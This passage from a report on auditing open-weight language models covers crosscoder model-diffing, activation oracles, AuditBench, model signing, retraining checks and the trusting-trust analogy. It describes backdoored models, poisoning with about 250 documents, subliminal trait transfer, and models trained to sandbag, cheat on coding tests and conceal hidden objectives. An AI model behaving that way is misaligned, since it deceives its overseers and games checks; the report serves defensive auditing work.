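They trained their crosscoders on 100 million pairs of activations from the models' middle layers. Half of the text came from web pages and half from chatbot conversations. The models split text into tokens differently, so the researchers first had to match up the corresponding stretches of text. The crosscoder for Llama and Qwen learned 131,072 features, about 200 of which were active at a time.

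Ordinary crosscoders tend to learn shared features, since a feature that helps with both models reduces the error twice. Jiralerspong and Bricken therefore divided the list in advance into features for the first model only, features for the second only, and shared ones. Training then minimised, apart from a small technical term,

error = ‖a − â‖² + ‖b − b̂‖²

where a and b are the two models' activations. The crosscoder could rebuild a only from the first model's own features and the shared ones, and b only from the second model's own features and the shared ones.

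A language model wrote a description of each feature, and the researchers picked out those that sounded concerning. Qwen3-8B, unlike Llama, had a feature for alignment with the Chinese Communist Party. It also had narrower features for the Party's positions on Taiwan, Hong Kong and "debt trap" diplomacy, the accusation that China lends to poor countries to gain power over them. The DeepSeek model had a Communist Party feature too, but this is weak confirmation because the model was built on Qwen's. Llama had a feature for American exceptionalism, and gpt-oss-20b had features for refusing to reproduce copyrighted text and for identifying itself as ChatGPT.

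The crosscoder found all these features without any labels or list of topics. But the researchers expected the political ones from earlier work and found them while looking for worrying descriptions. The copyright feature was the one they hadn't known about, so it is the best evidence that the method can find behaviour nobody asked about.

### Testing a feature by steering

A feature's description comes from the texts that activate it. A feature that responds to texts about censorship might represent the subject without making the model censor anything. Researchers test this by steering, which means changing the activations while the model writes its answer:

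new activations = old activations + s × the feature's pattern

A positive s strengthens the feature and a negative s weakens it. If the feature drives a behaviour, the model should show more of that behaviour when s is positive and less when s is negative.

Qwen3-8B normally refuses to answer a question about Tiananmen Square. When Jiralerspong and Bricken strengthened the Communist Party feature, the model wrote something like propaganda, and when they weakened it, the model gave a more truthful answer. They repeated this on 30 prompts at various strengths and had Claude Opus 4.1 rate the answers. Agreement with the Party's narratives rose and fell with the steering, while the answers remained coherent. Steering Llama with the same feature had almost no effect.

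The evidence for the American exceptionalism feature is more one-sided. Llama asserted American superiority when the researchers strengthened the feature, but weakening it produced nothing they could interpret. Strengthening is the weaker test, because amplifying a feature enough may make a model talk about a concept whatever the feature normally does. Amodei describes how Anthropic amplified a feature for the Golden Gate Bridge until Claude brought up the bridge in unrelated conversations, where the feature may have had no influence before. If weakening a feature removes a behaviour the model would otherwise show, the feature probably plays a part in ordinary use.

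Weakening the copyright feature stopped gpt-oss-20b from refusing, and strengthening it made the model refuse, on copyright grounds, to give a recipe for a peanut butter and jelly sandwich. With the feature weakened, though, the model mostly invented text instead of reciting the real work. The feature therefore seems to control refusal, not what the model remembers.

Other features had sensible descriptions but failed the test. One in Qwen responded to texts about Falun Gong, yet steering it didn't consistently change the model's answers. None of these experiments measured code security, so they don't explain the flaws CrowdStrike reported in code DeepSeek-R1 wrote.

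### False alarms and missed features

Jiralerspong and Bricken say that most of the features their method assigns to a single model don't reflect a meaningful difference in behaviour. They reserved 5 percent of the feature list for these single-model features, or at least 6,500 candidates, so an auditor would have many to check.

Nobody has a complete list of the true differences between Llama and Qwen, so the researchers can't give a false positive rate for real models. They simulated two models with 2,048 known concepts, 102 of which belonged to only one of the models. Their design found more of those 102 than an ordinary crosscoder did, but it usually raised more false alarms. Some of the false alarms were concepts that both models had, and others matched no concept at all. The researchers consider the extra false alarms acceptable because an auditor can test a doubtful feature by steering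 but can't test one that the crosscoder missed.

They also checked whether features were exclusive to one model. They translated each feature's pattern into the other model's activations with a separately trained conversion table, steered both models and had Claude compare the results. All the main features got the highest score for exclusivity, meaning that a simple conversion finds no matching pattern in the second model. The second model may still be able to recognise the concept, as Llama presumably can with Party propaganda even though it lacks Qwen's feature for it.

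Missed features are harder to measure. The crosscoder accounted for about 82 percent of the variation in the activations, and it would have missed anything represented only in the other 18 percent. The results also depend partly on chance. When the researchers trained the Llama and Qwen crosscoder from three different random starting points, they found the broad Communist Party feature every time, but American exceptionalism and the narrower Chinese features in only two of the three runs. An auditor should therefore train several crosscoders and combine the results. In early experiments, the method also struggled to compare base models with their fine-tunes, the comparison many auditors would most like to make.

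### Teaching a clean model to imitate the suspect

*Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning*, the September 2026 paper with the Harry Potter backdoor, describes another way to compare two models. The auditor takes a public model that they trust and trains it to reproduce the suspect model's activations on roughly 10,000 ordinary prompts. The trusted model learns to imitate the suspect's everyday behaviour, but the prompts are very unlikely to include the trigger, so it doesn't learn the hidden behaviour. The auditor then runs both models on new prompts and calculates

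gap for a prompt = sum over all layers of the distance between the two models' activations

A large gap suggests that the suspect is doing something the trusted model couldn't learn from ordinary prompts. The method is practical because the gap also tends to be large for prompts that only resemble the trigger. Prompts that mentioned Harry Potter without the trigger's obsessive tone had gaps about 6 standard deviations above average, and prompts expressing obsession with another fictional franchise were almost 3 above. An auditor who saw both kinds of prompt near the top of a list ranked by gap could soon guess the trigger.

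The researchers had Claude Opus 4.7 write 518 groups of ten prompts on all kinds of subjects, then ranked the groups by their gaps. In this table, a score of 1 means the groups related to the hidden behaviour came first.

| Suspect model | Score | Average score of a random ranking |
|---|---|---|
| Eight models with backdoors | 0.40 to 0.85 | 0.17 to 0.31 |
| Gemma 2, trained to do badly on tests | 0.87 | 0.17 |
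| OLMo, trained to cheat on coding tasks | 1.00 | 0.14 |
| Qwen2.5-7B, possible political censorship | 0.30 | 0.16 |
| DeepSeek-7B, possible political censorship | 0.22 | 0.16 |

The paper calls the signal for both Chinese models modest, which overstates the DeepSeek result. Random rankings vary by about 0.05, so a score of 0.22 could easily be luck, and none of DeepSeek's ten highest groups related to censorship. The evidence for Qwen2.5 is better, with a score of 0.54 using a different measure of distance.

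OLMo's perfect score also deserves some caution because it depends on a single relevant group, about grading criteria. Nearly all of the model's later training involved graded tasks, which might have produced a gap in that group even if the model hadn't learned to cheat.

The researchers also asked for a few groups of prompts close to the triggers, reasoning that any large collection would contain some. That assumption seems fair for Harry Potter but not for an arbitrary string of characters, which no ordinary prompt resembles. They tested only models with about 7 to 9 billion weights.

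Even a clear gap doesn't show why the models differ. For the Chinese models, the gap on political questions shows that training after the base model changed how they process those questions, but according to the paper, it can't show whether anyone installed the behaviour on purpose. Later training doesn't always produce such a gap, since a comparable pair of Llama 2 models had none. Still, a side effect of the training would look the same as deliberate censorship. Jiralerspong and Bricken likewise make no claim about how the Communist Party feature got into Qwen.

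### Asking questions about activations

An activation oracle is a language model trained to answer questions about another model's activations. The auditor runs the suspect model on a prompt, copies its activations into the oracle and asks something like, "Is the model hiding a word, and if so, which one?"

In *Activation Oracles*, Karvonen, Chua and colleagues (2025) trained their oracles on about a million examples of three tasks: answering questions about the examined model's standing instructions, classifying texts (for instance as positive or negative), and predicting the words just before or after the point where the activations came from. Training an oracle for Qwen3-8B took ten hours on a single high-end chip. The same oracle worked on fine-tuned versions of that model without further training.

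The researchers tried the oracle on models that had learned to give hints about a secret word without ever saying it. The oracle named the word 21 percent of the time, compared with 4 percent for the best earlier interpretability method. On another test, in which the model followed hidden instructions, the oracle scored 59 percent and the best earlier method 52 percent. The oracle matched or beat the best prompting method on two of three such tests. Karvonen and colleagues warn that its answers are often wrong guesses, with no indication of uncertainty.

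In *Current activation oracles are hard to use*, Jakkli, Rajamanoharan and Nanda (2026) asked oracles about a Qwen model's reasoning on maths and logic problems, and 49 percent of the answers were vague or generic. They also suspected that the oracles were often reconstructing the nearby text and answering from that. To check, they found phrases, such as "No, because it's a", that the model had written both when a question contained all the necessary information and when something was missing. In 53 of 54 cases, the oracle gave the same answer whether or not information was missing.

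In the test on political censorship, the oracle for Qwen correctly reported that the model was withholding information about Tiananmen Square. But the oracle was a fine-tuned copy of Qwen, so it already had that information. An ordinary copy of Qwen given only the conversation did about as well, and the oracle sometimes revealed more when it received no activations at all. An auditor should always test the oracle without activations, because if it gives the same answer, it isn't reading anything from the model being audited.

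Oracles have since improved. In *Building Better Activation Oracles*, Bauer, De Schamphelaere and colleagues (2026) got more specific answers by replacing the training questions and feeding in activations from five layers instead of one. They also found that some of the earlier failures came from oracles answering "No" to almost every question. On one task, detecting when a model was flattering the user, an oracle's yes-or-no answers were no better than chance, but the probability it gave to "Yes" was a good indicator of flattery.

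The simplest proposed remedy for made-up answers is to ask the oracle the same question ten times and accept only an answer it gives at least eight times. On the secret-word test, this raised accuracy from 47 to 94 percent, but left an answer for only 19 percent of cases. That trade-off works well for an auditor who wants reliable leads, though it leaves the other 81 percent of cases unresolved.

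In May 2026, Fraser-Taliente and colleagues at Anthropic trained one language model to describe activations in words and a second to rebuild the activations from the description alone. A more accurate reconstruction means the description must contain more information, so the pair can learn without anyone supplying correct descriptions. When an early version of Claude Opus 4.6 replied in Russian to a question in English, the descriptions suggested that it represented the user as a native Russian speaker. This led the researchers to faulty training examples in which someone had translated the questions into English but not the answers.

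These descriptions also contain invented details, such as a particular king's name when the text mentions only his dynasty. The researchers therefore look for themes that recur across several neighbouring tokens and confirm them by other means. Auditors can try the trained versions the researchers released for popular open models.

### Whether these tools beat testing

Anthropic ran an experiment in 2025 to see whether investigators could find a hidden objective in a model. One group trained a model to exploit flaws in the system that graded its answers, and to conceal this. Four teams who didn't know the objective then investigated. *AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) reports that three of the four found it. Those three could examine the model's weights and training data, while the fourth could only send it prompts.

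The result is good evidence that access helps, but it doesn't show how much interpretability contributed. Amodei writes that some of the successful teams used interpretability tools productively. The teams could also search the training data, which someone auditing an open-weight model usually can't do. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues later gave the same model to AI agents and found that those with activation descriptions did better than those without. Some of these agents succeeded without the training data, which is closer to the situation of an auditor with a downloaded model.

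A test with one model and four teams is too small to settle the question, so Sheshadri and colleagues made 56 models. They chose 14 hidden behaviours, such as flattering the user, favouring Russia's interests in policy discussions or arguing against AI regulation. They trained each behaviour into Llama 3.3 70B in two ways, with example conversations or with documents describing the behaviour, and then used one of two methods to teach each model not to confess.

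An AI agent, Claude Haiku 4.5, investigated each model 16 times with each set of tools. It made ten guesses at the end of each investigation, and the researchers counted the investigation as a success if any guess was right.

| What the agent had besides ordinary chat | Success rate |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 35.5% |
| A helper that has the model continue pieces of plain text | 58.0% |
| A helper that has the model write the user's side of a conversation | 53.2% |
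| A helper that chooses the first words of the model's answers | 51.6% |
| Summaries from Petri, an automated testing program | 30.9% |
| A version of the model steered towards honesty | 22.3% |

The three helpers did best, and none of them reads activations. Each uses a second AI model to write many varied prompts, runs them and gives all the results to the agent. Without this help, the same techniques did no better than ordinary chat, mainly because the agent used them badly or not at all. The techniques require full control over the text that goes into the model. People who download the weights always have this control, but customers of a closed model often don't. Open weights can therefore improve an audit even when it doesn't examine activations.

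Sparse autoencoders helped little on average with any type of model. Activation oracles and one form of steering did better. On models trained on documents and given the weaker training not to confess, the agent's average success rate was 46.9 percent with five internal tools and 40.2 percent without them. The rate hardly changed on models trained on conversations and given the same weaker training. On models given the stronger training not to confess, the agent did slightly worse with the internal tools. The hardest models to audit were those trained on example conversations and given the stronger training, where no tool of any kind added more than about 2 percentage points.

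Internal tools sometimes helped the agent a lot. One model trained with documents argued against AI regulation only when someone mentioned specific legislation. With ordinary chat, the agent found this in 1 of 16 attempts. With a sparse autoencoder, it saw active features for AI governance and criticism of government, asked about those subjects and succeeded 8 times. It succeeded 14 times with an activation oracle, but 15 times with each of two of the prompting helpers.

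In other cases the tool produced the right clue and the agent missed it. Another model cheated on impossible programming problems by writing code that gave the expected test answers. The autoencoder showed features for the input and output formats of programming contests, which were closely related to this behaviour, but the agent kept asking general questions about puzzles. Sheshadri and colleagues call this the tool-to-agent gap. A person or a stronger agent might have followed up the clue, since the agent, Haiku 4.5, was a small model and is now an old one.

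The setup may also have limited what the internal tools found. The autoencoder and the oracle used activations from the same 50 general prompts for every model. A feature that activates only when someone mentions a particular law won't show up unless one of those prompts comes close to the subject, so reading activations only reduces the need to guess the right prompt.

### Amodei, Nanda and the question of reliability

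Amodei thinks interpretability can become a dependable check. He argues that prompting can't establish whether a model is deceptive, because a deceptive model will tell its testers what they want to hear. He compares prompting to asking people whether they are terrorists. He wants an "MRI for AI", a scan with a high chance of finding tendencies to lie or seek power, weaknesses in safeguards and many other problems. In 2025 he bet strongly that this would exist within 5 to 10 years. Anthropic's own goal was for interpretability to "reliably detect most model problems" by 2027.

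Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind used to find this argument convincing, but by 2025 he thought it held interpretability to a lower standard than testing. Interpretability tools miss some things and misdescribe others, and researchers have no known correct answers to check them against. A model may also have many messy special cases alongside the tidy mechanisms researchers like to study. A capable enough model might learn to compute in ways the tools can't read. Above all, finding signs of deception is much easier than proving there are none, because nobody knows how much of a model one would have to understand to be sure.

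Nanda still thinks the work is worth doing, although he regards the field's most ambitious vision as "probably dead", according to Wiblin, who interviewed him for 80,000 Hours. In the interview, Nanda called himself "a big convert to probes" and recommended a portfolio of methods. If the methods make different mistakes, one may catch what another misses. In a December 2025 talk, *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability*, he pointed to Anthropic's research on whether Claude Sonnet could tell that it was being tested, where simple steering had worked better than more complicated techniques.

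Amodei and Nanda disagree about whether the scan will ever be reliable, but their views of today's tools are closer than that suggests. Amodei never claimed that the tools of 2025 were reliable, and he wants to use the future scan together with other techniques. Nanda was mainly thinking about AI far more intelligent than people, and he allows that AI systems doing the research might produce breakthroughs he can't foresee.

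The work on describing activations in words is the best new evidence for Amodei's view, because it gave useful leads on a leading commercial model and beat other methods on the auditing game. AuditBench, which several Anthropic researchers helped write, supports Nanda's view. On its hardest group of models, the agent's success rate averaged 22 percent across all the tools, even with ten guesses. Those results are from February 2026, and better agents would probably score higher, but detecting most problems in 2027 would take a very large improvement. It is too early to judge Amodei's longer-term bet.

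Neither result addresses Nanda's point about proving that nothing is there, because every model in AuditBench had a planted behaviour, and so did the one in the auditing game. The success rates measure how often an investigator finds a planted behaviour, not how often the same investigator, given a harmless model and asked for ten guesses, would correctly say that there was nothing to find.

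## Checking where the model came from and whether it can be rebuilt

An auditor who can't inspect a model any further can still check how it was made. Security engineers have had to do this with ordinary programs since the 1980s, when one of them showed that reading source code isn't always enough.

### Thompson's compiler and Wheeler's answer

Ken Thompson, a co-creator of Unix, described the problem in his 1984 lecture *Reflections on Trusting Trust*. A compiler, which turns source code into machine code, is itself compiled from source code, usually by its own previous version.

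Thompson's altered compiler recognised two programs. When it compiled the program that checks passwords, it added a backdoor. When it compiled the compiler's own source code, it added both alterations to the new compiler. Thompson could then delete both from the source, and anyone who compiled the clean source would still get an altered compiler. According to Schneier on Security's *Countering "Trusting Trust"*, he tried this on an experimental victim, who noticed nothing even when examining the machine code, because the compiler had also tampered with the tool for reading it. Daring Fireball's *Ken Thompson* (2015) quotes his moral, that "no amount of source-level verification or scrutiny" protects people from untrusted code.

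*Fully Countering Trusting Trust through Diverse Double-Compiling* (Wheeler, 2009) sets out a defence against the trusting trust attack, which most experts had for years assumed was impossible to defend against. The method requires a second compiler from an unrelated source.

1. Compile the suspect compiler's source code with the second compiler. This produces a working copy of the suspect compiler, although its machine code looks different because the second compiler translates in its own way.
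2. Use this copy to compile the same source code again.
3. Compare the result, byte for byte, with what the suspect compiler produces from its own source code.

If the suspect compiler has not been tampered with, it and the copy follow the same instructions, so they must produce identical files, and any difference needs explaining. If the files match, they correspond to the source code, unless both compilers contain the same hidden alteration. The source code could still contain something malicious, but a person can now find it by reading the code.

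A model's training data and training code are like source code, and its weights are like the machine code compiled from it. Auditors would like to confirm that the published weights came from the stated data and code. Few developers release enough for that, so auditors usually have to settle for weaker checks.

### Hashes and signatures

The simplest check is to compare a file's hash with the one the developer published. Nesbitt (2026) points out in *Signing is for the bad days* that a match shows the file hasn't changed, but not that it was right in the first place. An attacker who takes over a developer's web page could replace both the file and the published hash.

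A digital signature ties the hash to an identity. The developer signs with a private key, and anyone can verify the signature with the matching public key. *An Introduction to the OpenSSF Model Signing (OMS) Specification* (Maruseac, Wickens and colleagues, 2025) describes a standard format for signing models. A single signature covers a list of the hashes of every file in a release, so verification fails even if an attacker changes only the chat template. The chip maker NVIDIA has signed all its own models in its online catalogue this way since March 2025, according to its *Bringing Verifiable Trust to AI Models*.

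A valid signature proves that the holder of the key signed these exact files. CoSAI's *Signing ML Artifacts* (2025), guidance from an industry coalition on AI security, says that signing doesn't guarantee a model's performance, fairness or robustness. A signed model could still contain a backdoor that the developer planted or unknowingly picked up from the training data. An employee could also change the weights after training but before anyone signs them, which is why the coalition recommends signing as early as possible.

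In addition, many people run a compressed copy in the GGUF format, often made by a third party, rather than the files the developer signed. The third party can sign the copy too, but the signature only shows who made it, not that it is a faithful copy of the original. To check that, someone has to repeat the compression and compare hashes.

In *What You Sign Is Not What You Run*, Liu and Tsai (2026) checked whether outsiders could rebuild the model files in 198 of the most downloaded GGUF repositories on Hugging Face. None of the repositories recorded everything needed, because none described the software build that made the files. By comparison, Debian, a Linux operating system, can exactly reproduce over 96 percent of its packages in its own tests.

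Rounding is part of the difficulty. Some processors can multiply two numbers and add a third in one operation, rounding once instead of twice. A compiler setting determines whether they do, and the resulting difference in the last digit can change how the program compresses a whole block of weights. Liu and Tsai first tried to rebuild files of one common type for four repositories using only the published information, and none matched. After they worked out the missing settings, seven of eight files matched exactly on one common type of processor and five of eight on another.

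The information is missing mostly because it wasn't recorded, and an auditor can avoid this gap by compressing the signed original instead of downloading a copy that a stranger compressed. Neither option helps if the original weights are malicious, because an accurate conversion would preserve the problem.

### Records of ancestry and training

Developers can also sign a statement about how they made a model, naming the base model, the datasets and the training process. The signature shows who made the statement and that nobody has altered it since. The statement can still be false or incomplete, but the signature makes it hard for the developer to blame someone else for it.

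Auditors can test some claims about a model's ancestry against its weights, as Sionic AI tried to do with Solar Open. The UK AI Security Institute's *Managing risks from increasingly capable open-weight AI systems* compares such methods to fingerprinting in criminal investigations, in that people can get around them with some effort but they are still useful.

A record also has to cover any earlier model that the developers built on. DR Tulu, a model for research tasks, comes with its data and training code, but its developers started from an open-weight model whose training data isn't fully available, so *Project Greenhouse* (2026) doesn't count it as fully open. An auditor could examine everything DR Tulu's developers did and still know little about what it inherited from the earlier model.

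Article 53 of the European Union's AI Act requires anyone who puts a general-purpose AI model on the European market to publish a "sufficiently detailed summary" of the content used to train it and to have a policy for complying with copyright law. Providers who release a model under a free and open-source licence, with its weights and information on its architecture and use, must still publish the summary, but they are excused from some other paperwork unless the model is powerful enough to pose what the law calls systemic risk.

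Under the European Commission's template, the summary must include the names of large public datasets, the types and rough amounts of data, and the internet domains that supplied the most scraped text. Large companies must list the top 10 percent of domains, and smaller ones the top 5 percent or 1,000 domains, whichever is fewer. The duty has applied to new models since 2 August 2025, but models already on the market by then have until 2 August 2027. DeepSeek-R1 and Qwen3-8B both came out before 2 August 2025.

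These summaries will help an auditor see whether a developer used a particular website or relied heavily on text written by other AI models. The law doesn't require anyone to publish the data itself, so an auditor can't use a summary to look for a poisoned document or to rebuild the model.

### What public training data adds

A few developers do publish everything. The best known is the Allen Institute for AI (Ai2), the American research nonprofit behind OLMo. *Olmo 3* (Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues, 2025) describes models with 7 and 32 billion weights, released with their training data, code, intermediate checkpoints and training logs. Ai2's *Introducing Olmicro* (30 November 2026) presents the newest release in the family, five smaller models with between 275 million and 2.7 billion weights, and 1,707 checkpoints saved during training. Other organisations have done the same, and the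 *Instella-MoE Technical Report* (2026) describes a 16-billion-weight model with every training stage public.

An auditor who has the training data can answer questions that can't be answered from the weights alone. If Microsoft's scanner suggested a trigger for an Olmo model, the auditor could find and read every training document that contains that string. If a group of those documents paired the string with strange behaviour, the auditor would have found the likely cause and perhaps the website it came from. For DeepSeek-R1, nobody outside the company can even check how often code and Tibet appear together in the training data.

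OLMoTrace, Ai2's tool for tracing a model's answers back to its training data, searches trillions of tokens for passages that match the output word for word (Liu, Blanton and colleagues, 2025, *OLMoTrace*). Its index, called a suffix array, lists every position in the training text, sorted alphabetically by the text that follows. Because the list is sorted, each look rules out half of the remaining entries, so 43 looks are enough to search 5.9 trillion positions, about the length of Olmo 3's main training run. The tool keeps the longest matches and ranks the documents that contain them.

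A match shows that the model could have learned the passage from that document, but not that the document caused the answer, since a common phrase may appear in thousands of places. The tool can also miss a source if the model changed the wording. *Efficient and Scalable Provenance Tracking for LLM-Generated Code Snippets* (2026) tested the tool on code with renamed variables. The tool did well on fragments of seven tokens, but on fragments longer than 15 tokens it ranked the true source much lower than another method did, because each new name broke up the match.

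To test whether data caused a behaviour, researchers have to change the data and train the model again. The interpretability company Goodfire did this with Olmo's preference training, a late stage in which the model learns from pairs of better and worse answers. This stage had improved Olmo overall but made it more willing to help with harmful requests, for example when the user presented them as fiction. According to Ai2, Goodfire traced part of the change to pairs in which the answer marked as better went along with a harmful request and the other discouraged it. The researchers could then change the data and measure the effect against the official checkpoints.

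Goodfire's researchers also found a change that nobody had thought to test for. Olmo had become more likely to write fan fiction in which characters pass gas in a pond and kill the fish. Behaviour nobody asked about is hard to find with any method. The preference pairs were public before Goodfire began, but the researchers still needed a special method to find the ones that mattered. They write that the instructions in such a dataset "cannot be naively inspected".

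### Poisoned documents in a very large collection

Preference datasets contain hundreds of thousands of examples, and the main training data is far larger. A person reading 250 words a minute without a break would need about 34,000 years to get through 5.9 trillion tokens. A program could check every document, but someone would have to tell it what to look for.

An attacker can plant a backdoor by adding only a few hundred documents to the training data. Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025), in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, trained 72 models with between 600 million and 13 billion weights. They mixed 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents into the data to teach the models to write gibberish after a trigger phrase. The backdoor didn't work reliably in any model with 100 documents, but with 250 it worked at every size, even though the largest models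 were trained on more than 20 times as much clean text as the smallest. Those 250 documents made up only 0.00016 percent of the largest models' training data.

If Olmo 3's training documents averaged 1,000 tokens each, there would be about 5.9 billion of them. If 250 were poisoned, a filter that caught them all and wrongly flagged only 1 clean document in 10,000 would also produce about 590,000 false alarms. The auditor could narrow down the flagged documents by looking for an odd string that several of them share, but an attacker could use an ordinary phrase instead.

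The backdoor in this experiment made models produce gibberish, which is a simple behaviour. Anthropic, whose researchers took part, says it is unclear whether the same number of documents would be enough for backdoors that write insecure code, or for models much larger than 13 billion weights. In a related test, in which a trigger made a model switch from English to German, further training on clean text gradually weakened the backdoor. Attackers also have to get their documents into the training data, which Anthropic considers a bigger obstacle than writing them. Still, the result is evidence against the idea that a huge amount of clean data makes a few bad documents harmless.

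### Traits that pass through unrelated data

A poisoned document contains its trigger, so a reader who knew the trigger could recognise the document. In 2025, Cloud and colleagues found that models can also pick up traits from data that contains no recognisable sign of them, an effect they called subliminal learning.

*Mechanist* (2026) summarises the standard experiment. Researchers give a model a trait, such as a love of owls, through its instructions or through fine-tuning. This teacher model then writes material unrelated to the trait, such as lists of numbers. The researchers remove anything badly formatted or possibly connected with owls. They use the rest to fine-tune a student, a fresh copy of the same base model, and then ask it about its favourite animal. The student is now more likely to say owls, although it was fine-tuned only on numbers.

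This happens because the student starts from the same weights as its teacher. Cloud and colleagues proved that, in this case, one small enough training step on the teacher's output can't move the student away from the teacher, whatever the output is about. The student learns to imitate the teacher's numbers by becoming more like the teacher in general, so it also picks up some of the teacher's preference for owls. The same mechanism can transmit misaligned behaviour, and *Subliminal Learning Crosses Modalities* (2026) cites work in which it transmitted backdoors.

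The effect is real but unreliable. *Subliminal Steering* (2026) found meaningful transfer in only one of four models when the teacher got its trait from instructions, and the method failed with a more complicated trait, the belief that AI is superior to humans. In *Regularization Amplifies Subliminal Learning* (Feng, Springer and colleagues, 2026), the effect was usually absent when training could change all the weights freely, but could be strong when training was limited to a small adapter. Adapters take little compute to train and are widely used, so the problem remains.

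The effect seems to require a shared base model, so an auditor can ask which model wrote any synthetic training data and whether it had the same base as the model under review. If it did, the auditor needs to read the data and also test the model that wrote it.

There may also be a way to find the trait without knowing what it is. Egan, Gilligan-Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Defence against the dark arts of distillation*, fine-tune one base model separately on several datasets from the same teacher and calculate the weight difference each time. The skills a model learns vary from dataset to dataset, but the trait should come through about equally in all of them. The method therefore looks for directions of change in the weights with a high value of roughly

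consistency = average change / variance of the change

Exaggerating the change in the best direction made models mention the teacher's favourite animal in answers about other things. The method returns a direction whether or not there is a trait, so someone has to test what that direction does. Egan and colleagues have tried the method only on animal preferences. It also requires several datasets from the same teacher, which an auditor is unlikely to have unless the developer cooperates.

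### Training the model again

The strongest check is to retrain the model from the published data and code. If the result behaves like the original, the developer's account is probably close to the truth, and if it doesn't, the developer may have left something out.

The second model will rarely have exactly the same weights. An auditor can copy the random starting weights and the order of the data if the developer recorded them, but rounding is harder to control, and it can make the same numbers add up to different totals depending on the order in which they are added. In bfloat16, the two-byte format of Qwen3-8B's weights, the next number after 256 is 258. Adding 1 to 256 gives 257, which rounds back to 256, and adding another 1 gives 256 again. Adding the two 1s first gives 2, and 256 + 2 = 258.

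Chips usually add numbers in a more precise format, which reduces rounding errors but doesn't remove them. Training splits each sum among many processors, and the order of addition can change with the type of chip, the number of chips and the software version. Each training step starts from the previous step's weights, so tiny differences can grow over a long run. They can grow faster in reinforcement learning, the stage in which a model learns from its own attempts at problems, because one different token can lead to a different attempt and so different training data. Developers can fix the order of the calculations, but this slows training, and the auditor would normally need the same hardware and software.

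Wheeler's test works because compilers that haven't been tampered with produce identical files. Without identical weights, an auditor has to compare how the two models behave or look for suspicious differences inside them, and both methods have gaps. Training runs also differ when nobody has tampered with them, so the auditor might need several more runs to learn how much difference is normal.

Rebuilding a large model would be expensive. Ettinger and colleagues report that training their 32-billion-weight reasoning model took about 56 days on 1,024 high-end chips, which they price at $2.75 million. Small models cost much less. According to Ai2, the first and longest training stage of the smallest Olmicro model takes about a day on one machine with eight chips, while training the largest takes about a week on 16 such machines.

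Checkpoints let an auditor test a training run without repeating all of it. The auditor can start from one checkpoint, train on the recorded data until the next, and see whether the result is close to the checkpoint the developer published. This works well if the developer lied about the whole run, but less well if they cheated only briefly. If a run has 300 intervals between checkpoints and the developer used secret data in only one, an auditor who repeats 30 intervals at random has a 90 percent chance of missing it.

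Retraining can expose secret training data or weights that someone edited afterwards, which are the closest equivalents of Thompson's trick. But even a perfect match wouldn't show that the published data is safe. If the 250 poisoned documents are in that data, retraining will put the same backdoor into the new model.

### Semgrep and its critic

In July 2026, Semgrep used Thompson's lecture to argue that even open-weight models are far harder to verify than ordinary software. A model might inherit a backdoor from something earlier in its history, and buyers have no reliable way to detect it. Semgrep acknowledged that there was no public evidence that anyone had deliberately poisoned a widely used open model. It called for independent auditors and asked developers to open up their data and training.

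flyingpenguin's *Why Semgrep Is Wrong About Open Weights*, a reply on a security blog, agrees with that request but not with the argument for it. In flyingpenguin's reading, Thompson's lesson was about checking how software is built, and Wheeler solved the problem through independent reproduction. For a model, that would mean retraining from data whose origin someone has vouched for, which outsiders can do only if the data is open.

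Semgrep is right about the present state of inspection, and the published error rates for scanners and interpretability tools don't contradict it. But its argument gives buyers no reason to prefer a closed model, which can inherit a backdoor just as easily and which outsiders can't download and examine. Semgrep also wrote that the 2025 poisoning research showed a small number of samples can produce persistent behaviour, but as flyingpenguin suggests, the evidence for persistence came mainly from Anthropic's earlier work on sleeper agents. In the poisoning study, training on clean data weakened the backdoor.

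As the reply rightly points out, maliciously fine-tuning a model creates files with a new hash, so a client who accepts only files with the original hash is safe from that attack. It is also right that customers of an online service have no such protection, because the company can change the model without telling them.

Other parts of the reply are too confident. Anthropic's probes distinguished sleeper agents' bad behaviour from normal behaviour almost perfectly, but they detect a model that is about to misbehave, so the trigger must already be in the prompt. This makes them weaker evidence that detection works than the reply suggests. The GGUF files that Liu and Tsai examined don't fit the claim that signing solved the problem of malicious variants years ago. Retraining is also not a full equivalent of Wheeler's test, since the weights won't match exactly and nobody can read all the data.

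The reply's best argument also applies to very few of the models people call open. Outsiders with enough money could retrain Olmo 3. They can check the hashes of DeepSeek-R1 and Qwen3-8B, but they can't retrain either model because the developers haven't released the training data.
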